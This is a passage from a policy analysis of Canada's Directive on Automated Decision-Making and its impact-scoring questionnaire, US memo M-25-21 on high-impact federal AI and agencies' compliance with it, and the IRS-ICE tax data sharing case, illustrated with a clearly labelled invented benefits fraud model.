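The directive applies to systems that a department developed or bought after 1 April 2020, and to earlier ones only if the department significantly modifies them, for instance by using them on a new group of people. Routine maintenance and security patches don't count as significant changes, so a benefits system bought in March 2020 could run indefinitely without an assessment. When the Treasury Board added duties on 25 April 2023, it gave departments until 25 April 2024 to make systems already covered comply with new rules on subjects such as bias testing and data governance, according to the copy of the *Directive on Automated Decision-Making (Canada)*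 in AGORA, an archive of AI policies.

### The questions and the raw score

The questionnaire has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, or what the department is doing to reduce that risk. The answers to the risk questions add up to a raw impact score of at most 169 points. The table shows the maximum for each area, as listed in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (last updated 28 May 2026). The last column contains invented scores for the benefits agency's fraud model.

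| Area | What the team describes | Questions | Maximum points | Fraud model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project | Reasons for automating, groups served, public scrutiny | 10 | 22 | 12 |
| System | Capabilities, who built it, who is accountable for it | 9 | 17 | 8 |
| Algorithm | Whether it is secret, hard to explain or still learning | 9 | 15 | 9 |
| Decision | The kind of decision, such as a benefit or entry to Canada | 1 | 8 | 4 |
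| Impact | How serious, lasting and reversible the effects are | 20 | 52 | 25 |
| Data | Source, sensitivity, sharing and links to other systems | 16 | 55 | 30 |
| Total | | 65 | 169 | 88 |

Data carries more points than any other area, nearly a third of the total. The Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) lists the full questions. The team records whether the system uses personal information, who collected it and who controls it. It gives the highest security classification of any input, on a scale up to Top Secret. It also states whether the system combines data from several sources and whether it connects to other IT systems. The fraud model would link the agency's own files to sensitive records that another institution had collected.

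In one question, on data minimisation, the team must say whether it has checked that it collects only personal information "directly related to" one of the institution's programs. Ten years of tax records on every adult might pass, because earnings are directly related to benefit fraud. The Secretariat's instructions also mention a stricter test from a separate privacy directive, that the information must be "demonstrably necessary". The agency would find this test much harder to meet, but the question itself doesn't include it.

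Many answers about impact are the department's own opinion. For example, it rates the likely effect on people's privacy and dignity from "little to no impact" to "very high impact" and explains its choice. The explanation shows its reasoning, but a department that wants its model approved has a reason to choose a lower rating, such as "moderate".

The Secretariat also tells teams that don't know an answer to select the option with the lowest score. This is prudent for mitigation questions, since a team gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm, but for risk questions it makes a system look safer when the team knows less about it. A department that bought a model and never asked the supplier how it works could get a lower risk score than one that asked and got a worrying answer.

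### When the privacy assessment happens

Canada also has a separate privacy impact assessment, similar to the British DPIA. The algorithmic questionnaire doesn't replace it, but does give teams credit for doing one. At the start of the design phase, a team states on the questionnaire whether it will carry out or update a privacy assessment before the system launches. It completes the questionnaire again before launch and states whether it has done so.

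A drawback of this order is that, for systems that learn from personal data, the most intrusive step can be over before the privacy assessment is complete. The benefits agency could promise an assessment, obtain the tax records, train the model and complete the assessment just before launch. Other privacy rules still apply during development, and the Secretariat tells teams to consult their institution's privacy office. Teams must also notify the Office of the Privacy Commissioner, the federal privacy regulator, about a proposed system and its foreseeable effects on privacy. A team that does both would hear objections early.

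The directive contains little about sharing data between public bodies and doesn't specify when one may give its records to another. Its main clause on data governance, in the 2023 text, requires departments to make sure that data is traceable and protected, that only appropriate people can access it, and that they collect, use, keep and dispose of it lawfully. It refers to other directives on privacy and security for the details.

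The questionnaire fills part of this gap. The team must state whether it will share personal information within the department or with another federal department, another government or a private body. In the mitigation part, the team also reports whether an agreement with appropriate safeguards covers any disclosure, which reveals when a data sharing agreement is missing. But a team that answers "no" only loses some mitigation points, and a team that answers "yes" doesn't have to include the agreement's terms.

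### How the score sets the safeguards

The department's final score, as a percentage of 169, places the system in one of four impact levels. Level I runs from 0% to 25%, level II from 26% to 50%, level III from 51% to 75% and level IV from 76% to 100%. The main duties in the 2023 text of the directive are:

| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling people about the system | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and a published description | Notice and a published description |
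| Who makes the final decision | The system may | The system may | A person | A person |
| Explaining decisions | General explanation online | General explanation online | Individual explanation of each refusal | Individual explanation of each refusal |
| Staff training | None | Written documentation | Documentation and courses | Repeated courses, with proof of completion |
| Extra approval to operate | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board |

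From level II up, at least one qualified expert must also review the system, and the department must publish the review or a summary. Level IV requires at least two experts. Data governance and security risk assessments are required at every level.

The fraud model scores 88 out of 169 points, or 52%, which puts it at level III. At that level, a person would have to make the final decision on each claim, and the department's most senior official would have to approve the system.

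The mitigation score can change this. Its maximum is 77 points. If a team earns at least 80% of them, the Secretariat's tool deducts 15% from the raw score. This rule was still in force in the May 2026 version. Suppose the benefits agency earns 62 mitigation points, just over 80%:

1. Fifteen per cent of 88 is 13.2.
2. Subtracting it leaves 74.8 points.
3. As a share of 169, that is 44%, so the model is now at level II.

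The model can now make final decisions without a person, and the agency no longer has to explain each refusal individually or get approval from its most senior official. With 61 mitigation points instead of 62, the model would have had no deduction and stayed at level III.

The deduction can lower a system's level only if its raw score is near the bottom of a band, and it cannot move a system with a very high raw score to level I. By the same arithmetic, a raw score of up to about 58% can fall from level III to level II, and one of up to about 88% from level IV to level III.

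A reasonable argument for the deduction is that a well-managed system is less risky and departments should have a reason to manage systems well. But many of the mitigation points are for records and processes, such as documenting a procedure for testing data for bias, publishing that procedure, and keeping an up-to-date log of changes to the model. These are worth having, but the deduction lets a department substitute them for a different kind of protection, such as a caseworker who can notice that a claimant's flagged "earnings" belong to someone else with the same name.

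The 80% threshold also gives teams just below it an incentive to find one more "yes". At the design stage, some of those answers are only promises. The team has to answer again before launch, and the Secretariat can ask for supporting documents, so a false answer carries some risk. It would be simpler to keep the mitigation score, which is useful to readers, but let the raw score alone determine the impact level.

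### An assessment for employment insurance

Employment and Social Development Canada, which runs employment insurance, has a model that picks out claims that would not change if recalculated, so that officers can concentrate on other cases. The Government of Canada's published *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* gives the model a raw score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29. There was no deduction, so the final score was also 30, which put the model at level I, the low end of the scale.

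Level I seems defensible, since the model doesn't refuse anyone a benefit. But if the model is wrong, someone may miss a recalculation that would have changed their payment. As a safeguard, the department's officers will do the recalculation if the client asks about their file. At level I, though, the department doesn't have to tell clients that it uses a model, so someone who was wrongly passed over might see no reason to ask.

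Level I systems don't need an expert review either, so a department that underestimates a system's impact can avoid the review most likely to catch the mistake. Privacy officials should check an assessment before the department publishes it, and anyone can read it afterwards, but both checks depend on someone noticing a problem in the department's own account.

### How many systems have an assessment

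The federal government published its first AI register on 28 November 2025 (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government*, 2025). For *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), Das, Tessono and colleagues read all 409 entries, from 42 organisations. They found few completed Algorithmic Impact Assessments, but didn't give a count. They also cite a separate register of automated tools in Canadian government, kept by the Starling Centre at Western University. Only 4% of the 303 tools in that register, or about 12, had a publicly available government assessment.

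These numbers suggest a serious gap, but neither is a compliance rate. Only 39% of the systems in the federal register were in production. Another 44% were in development, and departments don't have to publish an assessment yet at that stage. Many of the rest are tools for searching documents or drafting text, which need no assessment unless they contribute to decisions about people. The register also includes systems from exempt bodies, such as the tax agency's program for detecting fraudulent transactions. To calculate a rate, we would need to know which of the 409 systems the directive covers, and the fields that Das and colleagues list don't include this.

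The scarcity of assessments is more striking because systems with an assessment were easy to include in the register. The Government of Canada describes the register as an early version assembled from existing sources, including published Algorithmic Impact Assessments, access to information requests and answers to parliamentary questions. A system that nobody had asked about could more easily be missing. Das and colleagues could not find Chinook, a publicly criticised tool that immigration officers use to process visa and permit applications, though it may be listed under another name.

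About 21% of entries in the register report using personal information, but 24% don't specify their data practices. The most extensive data linking is in a border agency program that helps flag high-risk travellers and goods. It draws on 28 personal information banks, the government's official descriptions of its personal data collections. Das and colleagues found almost nothing in the program's entry about how officers check a flag before acting on it.

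In its *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment*, the Government of Canada had promised that the register would cover how each system uses data and what privacy and security measures are in place. The fields that Das and colleagues list include data sources and personal information banks but no privacy or security measures.

Das and colleagues conclude that the register risks making accountability a performance, because it describes what tools can do and leaves out how officials use them. That description fits many entries, but the verdict is harsh for a first version built from old documents. The researchers studied only the entries, so their findings can't show whether the departments that completed an assessment built better systems as a result.

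### What would show that an assessment changed a system

The Canadian procedure produces unusually good evidence of whether an assessment changes practice, because teams complete the questionnaire at the design stage and again before launch. Anyone with both versions could compare them. If the benefits agency had listed ten years of tax records in the first version and two years in the second, the assessment might have prompted the change. But the Secretariat tells departments to publish the revised version as the final result, so outsiders may never see the first one.

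Some answers in the published version can still help show whether the assessment changed a decision. Teams state whether they excluded any data and why, whether they considered a process without automation, and how they dealt with concerns raised during consultation. An answer such as "we removed postal codes after the privacy office objected" would be direct evidence of a changed decision, although the privacy office, rather than the assessment, might have caused the change.

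An assessment can influence which records a team requests if the team does it at the start of design, but a week before launch it can do little more than describe the system. Officials examined the timing of the assessments' release, among other issues, in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*. The 2023 text requires departments to publish the final results before a system goes into production.

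### What the reviews have changed

The Secretariat has reviewed the directive four times since 2020. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* reports that the responsible team calls the assessment a work in progress, and the questions and scoring have changed repeatedly. During the third review, which ended in 2023, people the Secretariat consulted wanted stronger links between the AI rules and privacy duties, and open data on which institutions comply. The Secretariat left the assessment's scoring for a later review, according to its *3rd review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*.

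The next review began in summer 2024. Its proposals, in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), addressed several of the weaknesses above:

- a senior official would approve each assessment and report to the Secretariat, before launch, that the system complies
- the Secretariat would publish a yearly summary of these reports
- people would receive notice of every system, including those at level I
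- departments would record complaints and cases in which staff overrode the system, and use them to correct problems
- the directive would also apply to independent offices that report to Parliament, including the Privacy Commissioner

One proposal would instead remove the duty to release the source code of government-owned systems. The Secretariat gave the reason that this duty no longer applied to any other government software.

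The reporting proposal's stated goal was to "increase and verify" compliance. This suggests that, five years after the directive took effect, the Secretariat could not reliably tell who was following it.

The Treasury Board amended the directive in June 2025. The current instructions for the assessment require departments to approve, review and update their assessments, as the Secretariat had proposed. They also mention a second reporting requirement with the same number as the proposed compliance report, so that report is probably now compulsory too. The questionnaire grew from 85 questions to 106, and the 15% deduction remains. Teams now consider, for example, how badly the system could affect someone by wrongly including or overlooking them, which is an important question for a fraud model.

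In January 2026 the Secretariat's *Guide on Departmental AI Responsibilities* recommended how departments should divide responsibility for AI. From January to March the government consulted the public on the next version of the register, and it planned to publish a report on the responses in the fall.

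## United States: required safeguards for high-impact federal AI

Canada's federal government sorts automated systems into four levels by score. In the United States, federal agencies decide only whether each use of AI is "high-impact". If it is, the agency must put seven safeguards in place or stop using the AI. An order to stop using a system is unusually strong for an internal policy, and agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply. Some withdrew tools around that date. Others decided that a tool was not high-impact after all, or kept using tools without all the safeguards.

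### From a public list to safeguards

In December 2020, President Trump's Executive Order 13960 set out principles for trustworthy AI and required agencies to list their AI uses. The public lists had to cover unclassified, non-sensitive uses, according to the Department of Homeland Security's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2025). Agencies also had to set up governance processes, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government*. Congress later wrote the inventory requirement into law.

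GAO, the audit office of Congress, found gaps or errors in 15 of 20 agencies' AI inventories for 2022. The other five gave complete information about every use they reported. Two agencies had listed tools that they later decided weren't AI. In February 2024, GAO checked the two cybersecurity tools in Homeland Security's inventory and found that one wasn't AI.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management, added safeguards in March 2024 under President Biden. Its memo M-24-10 created two categories of AI, "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting". Agencies had to apply extra controls to both and stop using tools that fell short by a set date, according to *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’*, an article from the federal technology news site FedScoop.

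Reporting also improved that year. Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow* notes that Homeland Security's AI inventory grew from 67 uses in 2023 to 158 active ones. The Federation of American Scientists counted 29 high-risk uses among them, and the department had documented how it was reducing the risks from 24 of those.

The second Trump administration rescinded M-24-10 but kept most of its structure. On 3 April 2025, OMB's director, Russell Vought, issued the replacement, M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought 2025). The new memo merged the two categories into one, "high-impact AI", and kept the inventories, the core safeguards, the waivers and the duty to stop. It also covers independent regulatory agencies, which the 2020 order did not. It puts more emphasis than M-24-10 did on adopting AI faster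 and removing "unnecessary and bureaucratic requirements" that hold it back.

Like Canada's directive, M-25-21 is binding policy, and it creates no rights for the public.

### The "principal basis" test

AI is high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests. These include civil rights, privacy, health, safety, and access to housing, credit, jobs and government services.

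Vought also lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including police risk assessments of individuals, facial recognition in law enforcement, decisions about who can receive benefits, and detection of fraud against government services. The invented benefits agency's fraud model belongs in the last group. But an official can rebut the presumption by explaining in writing to the agency's chief AI officer why the model doesn't meet the definition. The official might argue that the score only affects which claims an investigator opens first, and that the investigator's findings determine whether the claimant gets paid.

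The memo partly supports both sides of that argument. A use can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision, so adding an investigator at the end isn't enough to exempt it from the rules. However, according to a footnote, AI can be part of the process behind an important decision without being a principal basis for it, and Vought gives no method for telling the two apart. The stricter reading seems better for the fraud model, because opening an investigation is itself an action with serious effects on a claimant, and the score is the main reason for opening one. The European Commission reasons in much the same way about benefit flags under the AI Act.

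M-25-21's definition of AI leaves out systems that follow only human-written rules. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which divided a year's income by 26, would therefore not have been covered by the memo, although it would probably have come under Canada's directive. The memo also excludes AI in national security systems, and intelligence agencies don't have to apply the safeguards.

### The seven minimum practices

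| Practice | What the agency must do | Main qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | Test for expected real-world results and plan how to reduce risks | Can test from outside if it lacks the code, model or data |
| Impact assessment | Document the purpose, data, likely effects, costs and an independent review | The reviewer works for the same agency |
| Monitoring | Look for harm, including breaches of privacy law, and for changes in the system or its data | "Where feasible" |
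| Training | Teach operators to interpret and act on the output of that particular system | The agency sets the frequency |
| Human oversight | Provide suitable oversight and a fail-safe against serious harm | Fail-safe only "when practicable" |
| Appeals | Give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal | "When appropriate" |
| Feedback | Let users and the public comment, and use what they say | "Where appropriate" |

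None of the seven safeguards requires an agency to tell people that AI contributed to a decision about them. A claimant whose payments stop because of a fraud model could have a right to human review but never learn that a model was involved.

Most of M-25-21's privacy requirements are in the impact assessment. The team must summarise the data used to design, train, test and run the AI, describe how the agency collected and prepared it, and explain why it suits the purpose. The summary must also describe any information the data includes about groups protected by discrimination law. The team must document possible effects on the public's privacy and civil liberties, refer to any relevant privacy impact assessment, and describe how it plans to reduce the harm. A reviewer who did not help develop the AI then records any concerns, and a named official signs to accept the risk.

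These questions are useful, but the team doesn't have to say whether people supplied the data for a different purpose or whether less data would do, which are the two questions that would trouble the benefits agency most. It could complete the assessment by describing ten years of tax records on every adult and explaining that earnings help to predict fraud. Elsewhere Vought says agency policies should favour models "built with less data", which comes close to data minimisation, but this is an aim and not a condition of using a model. The memo's definition of "risks from the use of AI" also excludes risks to the privacy and security of training data, which agencies have to manage under other laws and policies.

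### How an agency can avoid the safeguards

An agency has three ways to keep using a tool in a sensitive area without applying all seven practices. It can decide that the tool isn't high-impact, run it as a pilot, or waive a practice.

A pilot must be limited in scale and duration, and the chief AI officer must certify it. People should be able to opt in or out when possible, and the agency must still apply the safeguards "where practicable".

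To waive a safeguard, the chief AI officer must find in writing that applying it to a specific system would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer can't delegate the decision, must recertify the waiver every year, and must report it to OMB within 30 days. The agency then publishes a summary with its reasons.

Agencies must also publish a summary whenever they decide that a presumed high-impact use doesn't qualify. Unlike waivers, these decisions don't need yearly renewal, so relabelling a tool is less work than waiving a safeguard for it. FedScoop's *Here’s how federal agencies say they’re tackling AI use under Trump* (2025) examined 20 compliance plans and found that most described a waiver process, but no agency said it had granted one.

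### Sharing data and models, and limiting suppliers

Vought uses firmer language about sharing than about the privacy risks of sharing. Agencies "must proactively share" custom-built code with the rest of the federal government when the AI is in active use. This code includes models and their weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Agencies must also prioritise sharing data across government and, where practicable, release AI code to the public. They can refuse if the law or a contract prevents sharing, or if sharing would create an identifiable risk to privacy, security, public safety or the agency's work.

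Vought acknowledges that a trained model can leak training data, but says only that agencies "should" assess the risk. An agency that doesn't look for privacy risks is unlikely to find any, so it has no reason to use the exception.

Suppose a student loan agency asks for a copy of the fraud model. The tax records would stay where they are, but the loan agency would be putting what the model had learned from them to a different use. Other laws determine whether the benefits agency could share the records themselves. Those laws, rather than M-25-21, were at issue in the disputes over the Department of Government Efficiency's access to agency data and over an agreement to share tax data.

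The memo is more protective when the recipient is a company. Contracts should keep the government's rights to its data and prevent unauthorised disclosure. They should also bar suppliers from using the data to train or improve their commercial products without the agency's express permission. This would address the problem of a chatbot company learning from case notes, at least where the agency has a contract with it. But Vought presents these terms as recommendations. Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the General Services Administration, which runs much of federal purchasing, issued a policy in October 2026 for new AI contracts that buyers could use immediately.

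### How many uses agencies called high-impact

OMB's combined inventory for 2025 lists 3,611 AI uses at 56 agencies, up from 1,757 the year before, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). It doesn't include every use, because OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) required agencies only to certify that they used common commercial AI products, not to list each one, unless the use was high-impact.

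AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* counts 445 high-impact uses in OMB's 2025 data, about 12% of the total. In 2024, roughly 16% were rights- or safety-impacting. Part of the decline comes from NASA, which reported 425 uses but only one as high-impact. Without NASA, the 2025 share would be about 14%. Some agencies also left the category out of their inventories.

Agencies labeled another 110 uses "presumed high-impact but determined not", about one for every four they accepted as high-impact. Homeland Security had almost as many uses in this group (46) as high-impact ones (51), according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (January 2026). One of the 46 was ELITE, software from the data analysis company Palantir that helps immigration officers find leads by extracting information from records such as warrants. The department reasoned that ELITE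 only produces addresses in a standard format, and that these aren't a principal basis for any decision.

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) went further, accepting only two of its nearly 450 uses as high-impact and rebutting the presumption for 13. The Department of Veterans Affairs, which also does a lot of medical work, put 59% of its uses in the category. One tool that HHS downgraded extracts information about parents from notices on children whom border officers have separated from them. HHS called the tool safety-impacting in 2024, but now says that it only pulls data from scanned notices and isn't a principal basis for decisions. That might be right, but staff may take longer to follow up on a separated child if the tool misses a parent's details, and HHS's two-sentence explanation doesn't let outsiders judge how likely this is. HealthLeaders, a health industry news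 site, found that HHS's data also left questions about monitoring and appeals unanswered.

### What happened on 3 April 2026

Agencies had a year to document the safeguards for each high-impact use, and after that they had to "safely discontinue" any use that didn't comply. For FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, reporters asked 28 agencies what they had done and compared the answers with the inventories. The main results were:

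| Agency | What it reported | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Completed the compliance fields for 90 deployed uses; retired four others or moved them back to development | Withdrawal, perhaps temporary for some |
| Labor | Paused or stopped any use that fell short | Withdrawal, on the department's word |
| State | Retired one pilot; no appeals information for its other two high-impact uses | Withdrawal, with gaps elsewhere |
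| Energy | Relabelled two uses of Microsoft's Copilot as not high-impact | Relabelling |
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | Relabelled a records system; one deployed high-impact use still incomplete | Relabelling, and continued use |
| NASA | Said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but listed monitoring as unfinished and no completed independent review | Continued use |
| Transportation, Commerce, HHS, Justice, Homeland Security | No reply and no updated inventory | Unknown |

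Veterans Affairs provides the best evidence in the table that the deadline changed something. It had far more tools to check than most agencies, including some that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams. Still, the completed fields show only that someone wrote an answer about each safeguard, and the safeguards themselves may not work. The four withdrawals would be stronger evidence if the department had said which safeguard each tool lacked.

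Relabelling isn't always evasion, because the first label may have been wrong. The Department of Energy's two relabelled uses were general office tools at a national laboratory, and Copilot seems unlikely to be a principal basis for decisions about anyone's rights. The department also reported one of the few waivers in force, for a Los Alamos tool that searches documents for lessons learned. The tool didn't need a waiver because the department had labelled it not high-impact.

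NASA and the EPA each admitted in their own inventories that a high-impact use of AI still lacked a required safeguard after the date by which the agency should have stopped that use. FedScoop did not report a penalty for either agency.

### Homeland Security's late update

Homeland Security had the most to explain. Its immigration enforcement agency, ICE, uses the Mobile Fortify app to identify people by comparing their faces and fingerprints with government records. In January, ICE listed the app as high-impact and in use since May 2025, but had no finished impact assessment, fail-safe or appeal process for it. A partial government shutdown had affected the department for several weeks by the deadline, which may explain some of the delay, but the memo had given it a year's notice.

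GAO found in February that DHS's January AI inventory contained the required information, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). But Levinson-Waldman and Stafford say in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (2026) that the department and ICE have failed to meet even minimal transparency standards. Both may be right, because an agency can fill a required field with "in progress".

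The Department of Homeland Security updated its AI inventory in July, three months late. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that the department had generally completed the safeguard fields for its high-impact uses and had also changed the status of several tools.

Some of these changes look like real withdrawals. ICE retired Hurricane Score, a model it had used since February 2019 to rate, from one to five, how likely people were to abscond while awaiting their immigration cases outside detention. It also retired a tool, introduced only in January, that scored job applicants' CVs. Both were high-impact, but ICE may have dropped them for other reasons. Valerie Wirtschafter, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, guessed that Hurricane Score hadn't been much help.

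Other changes only moved a tool outside the rules. ICE reclassified its licence plate reader as a pilot, although the tool had been in operation since September 2025. It also deleted the tool's safeguard entries, which had all read "in-progress". Without giving a reason, the border agency downgraded an app that verifies travellers' identities and deleted the safeguard information it had published. The department said it downgraded a tool for searching visa records because the tool was an advanced search function.

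In the update, the department also reclassified an airport screening tool as high-impact and provided information about its safeguards, although it called an appeal process "not applicable". It also disclosed that ICE had been using a translation tool in immigration interviews since June 2025. The earlier inventory had listed this tool as not yet in use.

### Disputes over the definition since the deadline

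M-25-21 still governed federal AI in autumn 2026, and agencies continued to argue over "principal basis". In August the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, advised other agencies that several common uses of AI in hiring are generally not high-impact. These include helping to evaluate individual applicants, although M-25-21 presumes that AI in employment decisions is high-impact. OPM reasons that if an official independently reviews the data, evaluates the AI's logic and then adopts its recommendation, the justification for the decision comes from the official's own review (Alder, 2026, *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*).

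OPM's argument works only if the review is as thorough as described. An official who has ten minutes for 200 applications will probably follow the ranking, which makes the AI the principal basis for the decision regardless of the written procedure. Agencies have also been losing the staff who would do such reviews. In October an IT manager at the Agriculture Department called keeping a person in the loop "untenable" after cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). The manager works on IT security and wasn't talking about hiring, but the staff shortage affects both.

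A real case at the Small Business Administration (SBA), which lends to small firms, resembles the invented fraud model. In April the SBA was among the agencies that had identified no high-impact uses. In September its inspector general found that it had no process for identifying them, according to *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026). The SBA had also left out of its inventory a pilot with Palantir to detect fraud in pandemic loans. Managers said the pilot wasn't high-impact, even though the model could flag loans as fraudulent. The inspector general disagreed, and the SBA accepted all six of his office's recommendations, including one to develop a better process for identifying high-impact uses. M-25-21 itself doesn't guarantee that an independent auditor will review such decisions.

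Under a directive that took effect in September 2026, Homeland Security's chief AI officer may now waive any of the department's own AI rules. These include its ban on using AI for improper large-scale monitoring of individuals, according to *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026). The directive also requires the department's privacy chief to ensure that AI "complies" with privacy protections, where the previous version required that it "does not erode" them. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, objected that the waiver requires no independent review or notice to Congress or the public, and has no expiry date.

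A waiver must still be consistent with government-wide policy, so the department should have to follow M-25-21's stricter procedure before it waives any of the seven safeguards. That procedure doesn't apply to the ban on monitoring, because M-25-21 contains no such ban.

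## United States: data sharing between agencies and the courts, 2025 and 2026

While federal agencies were documenting safeguards for their AI, the government was also sharing personal data on an unusually large scale. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) received access to many agencies' systems, and the tax agency sent people's addresses to immigration enforcement. The privacy safeguards promised in White House memo M-25-21 were for AI, but little of this sharing depended on AI. Judges and auditors instead applied older privacy and security rules. Those rules stopped the tax agency's sharing, but only after it had sent 47,289 addresses.

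### The orders that opened agency data

President Trump created DOGE on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14158. Its mission, according to GAO's *DOGE* (2026), was to make government more efficient by modernising its technology and software. The order required agency heads to take all necessary steps to give DOGE's central office full and prompt access to all unclassified records, software and IT systems. It also required DOGE to follow rigorous data protection standards, but didn't specify them. Many agencies set up their own DOGE teams, and later orders gave these teams work on staffing, deregulation and contracts.

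Executive Order 14243, of 20 March 2025, required agency heads to let designated officials see all unclassified records, and to share and combine records within and between agencies. The stated aim was to find waste, fraud and overpayments. That is a reasonable aim, and some fraud is only visible when agencies compare records. The invented benefits agency, for example, can't find hidden earnings in its own files.

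Both orders applied only as far as the law allowed, so confidentiality statutes remained in force. But the March order also required agency heads to withdraw or change internal guidance that hindered sharing. That could easily include an agency's own ethics guidelines on data sharing, and the agency might have to rewrite any that restricted it.

### Where AI was involved

DOGE used AI for some of its work. The Washington Post reported in February 2025 that DOGE staff had put sensitive Education Department data into AI software to look for spending cuts. ProPublica reported that June that a DOGE engineer used a language model to pick out Veterans Affairs contracts the department might cancel. But anyone with a login and the right permissions could read or copy the records without AI, and the audits and lawsuits were mainly about who had those permissions and why.

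The tax agency's transfer relied on an automated comparison of names and numbers in two files. Like Robodebt, the comparison followed only human-written rules, so M-25-21's requirements for impact assessment and human oversight almost certainly didn't apply.

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) could still have used AI on the tax agency's addresses after receiving them. It has AI tools that work with addresses, such as ELITE, the lead-finding software that Homeland Security decided was not high-impact. If ICE had loaded the addresses into such a tool, M-25-21 would have covered the tool but not the transfer. News reports on the case don't describe ICE doing this.

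### How the law protects tax records

Section 6103 of the Internal Revenue Code makes tax records confidential. The executive branch controlled access to them until 1976, when Congress tightened the law after the Watergate scandal exposed White House efforts to harass people on its "enemies list". The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, may now share a taxpayer's information only under an exception in the statute. This is stricter than the UK's test for reusing data, because officials can't decide that a new purpose is close enough to the old one.

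One exception, section 6103(i)(2), covers investigations of non-tax crimes. Another agency needs a court order to get information the taxpayer supplied, such as income declared on a return, but a valid written request is enough for information the IRS got elsewhere.

Addresses usually come from taxpayers. But the statute adds that, for these requests, a person's name, address and tax number don't count as information the taxpayer supplied. The IRS can therefore release an address without a judge's approval, on several conditions:

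- the head of the agency, or one of a few other senior officials, makes the request in writing
- the request gives the taxpayer's name and address, the tax years and the criminal law involved
- it also gives the specific reason why the information is relevant
- the information goes only to staff "personally and directly engaged" in the investigation, who use it for nothing else

An agency must supply an address to get one, which makes sense if it has an old address and wants the current one. The rule also helps ensure that the agency is asking about a particular person it has already identified.

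Deportation is a civil matter, so ICE can't use this exception just to find people to deport. Its agreement with the IRS relied mainly on the crime of failing to leave the country within 90 days of a removal order.

### ICE's three requests

ICE asked for tax data three times in 2025. In *Center for Taxpayer Rights v. Internal Revenue Service* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia reconstructed the requests from internal records, identifying the officials only by initials.

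In February, ICE made its first request to the IRS, for data on about 700,000 people with deportation orders. It wanted addresses, Social Security numbers, details of relatives and information about internet connections. The IRS refused after a legal review overseen by one of its officials.

On 7 April, four days after the White House issued M-25-21, the IRS and Homeland Security signed a data sharing agreement. Melanie Krause, the acting head of the IRS, resigned in protest, according to *Appeals Court Upholds Block on IRS-ICE Taxpayer Data Sharing Agreement* (Bramwell, 2026). On paper, ICE had to meet the statutory conditions for each person, and the IRS had to check every request and return any that did not meet them.

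In mid-June ICE asked for data on its "full alien population" of more than seven million people. An ICE official said the main goal was "to enrich" the agency's data with the most recent addresses. A second IRS official oversaw the review, and the IRS refused again. The head of ICE hadn't made the request, and ICE hadn't given a specific reason, promised to use the data only for criminal investigations, or properly identified the staff who would receive it.

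On 27 June ICE asked the IRS for the addresses of about 1.28 million people. Officials at the Treasury, the IRS's parent department, told IRS staff to get legal approval from someone other than the official who had overseen the second refusal. The new official approved the request the same day. On 7 August the IRS sent the addresses it had found.

Defenders of ethics guidelines argue that a written rule gives staff grounds to object. These officials could cite a statute with criminal penalties for wilful disclosure, which is much stronger than a guideline, and their objections had some effect. The IRS refused two requests, and the third covered far fewer people than the second and far less information than the first. But the Treasury got past the remaining objection by asking someone else, and an objection based on a guideline would hardly have been more difficult to overcome.

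### What the numbers count

The IRS compared ICE's file with its own records by computer. For most of the people it found, it looked for a taxpayer with the same first name, last name and tax number, but didn't compare addresses. Raymond (2026) reported in *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules* that the IRS only checked that ICE had entered a five- or nine-digit number in the address field, whether or not it was a real postal code.

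The IRS matched 47,289 of the 1.28 million people, or just under 4%. Some reports describe these people as "verified", which means only that the IRS found them in its records. It matched 42,695 of the 47,289, about 90%, by name and tax number, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026).

In February 2026 the IRS's chief risk officer, Dottie Romo, admitted to the courts that some of ICE's entries had been unusable. Some lacked a street name, and others read only "Unknown Address". Romo estimated that this affected fewer than 5% of the 47,289 people, or at most about 2,400. Two weeks later Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly wrote that the IRS had broken the law "approximately 42,695 times" (Hussein, 2026, *The IRS turned over confidential taxpayer info to ICE ‘approximately 42,695 times’*).

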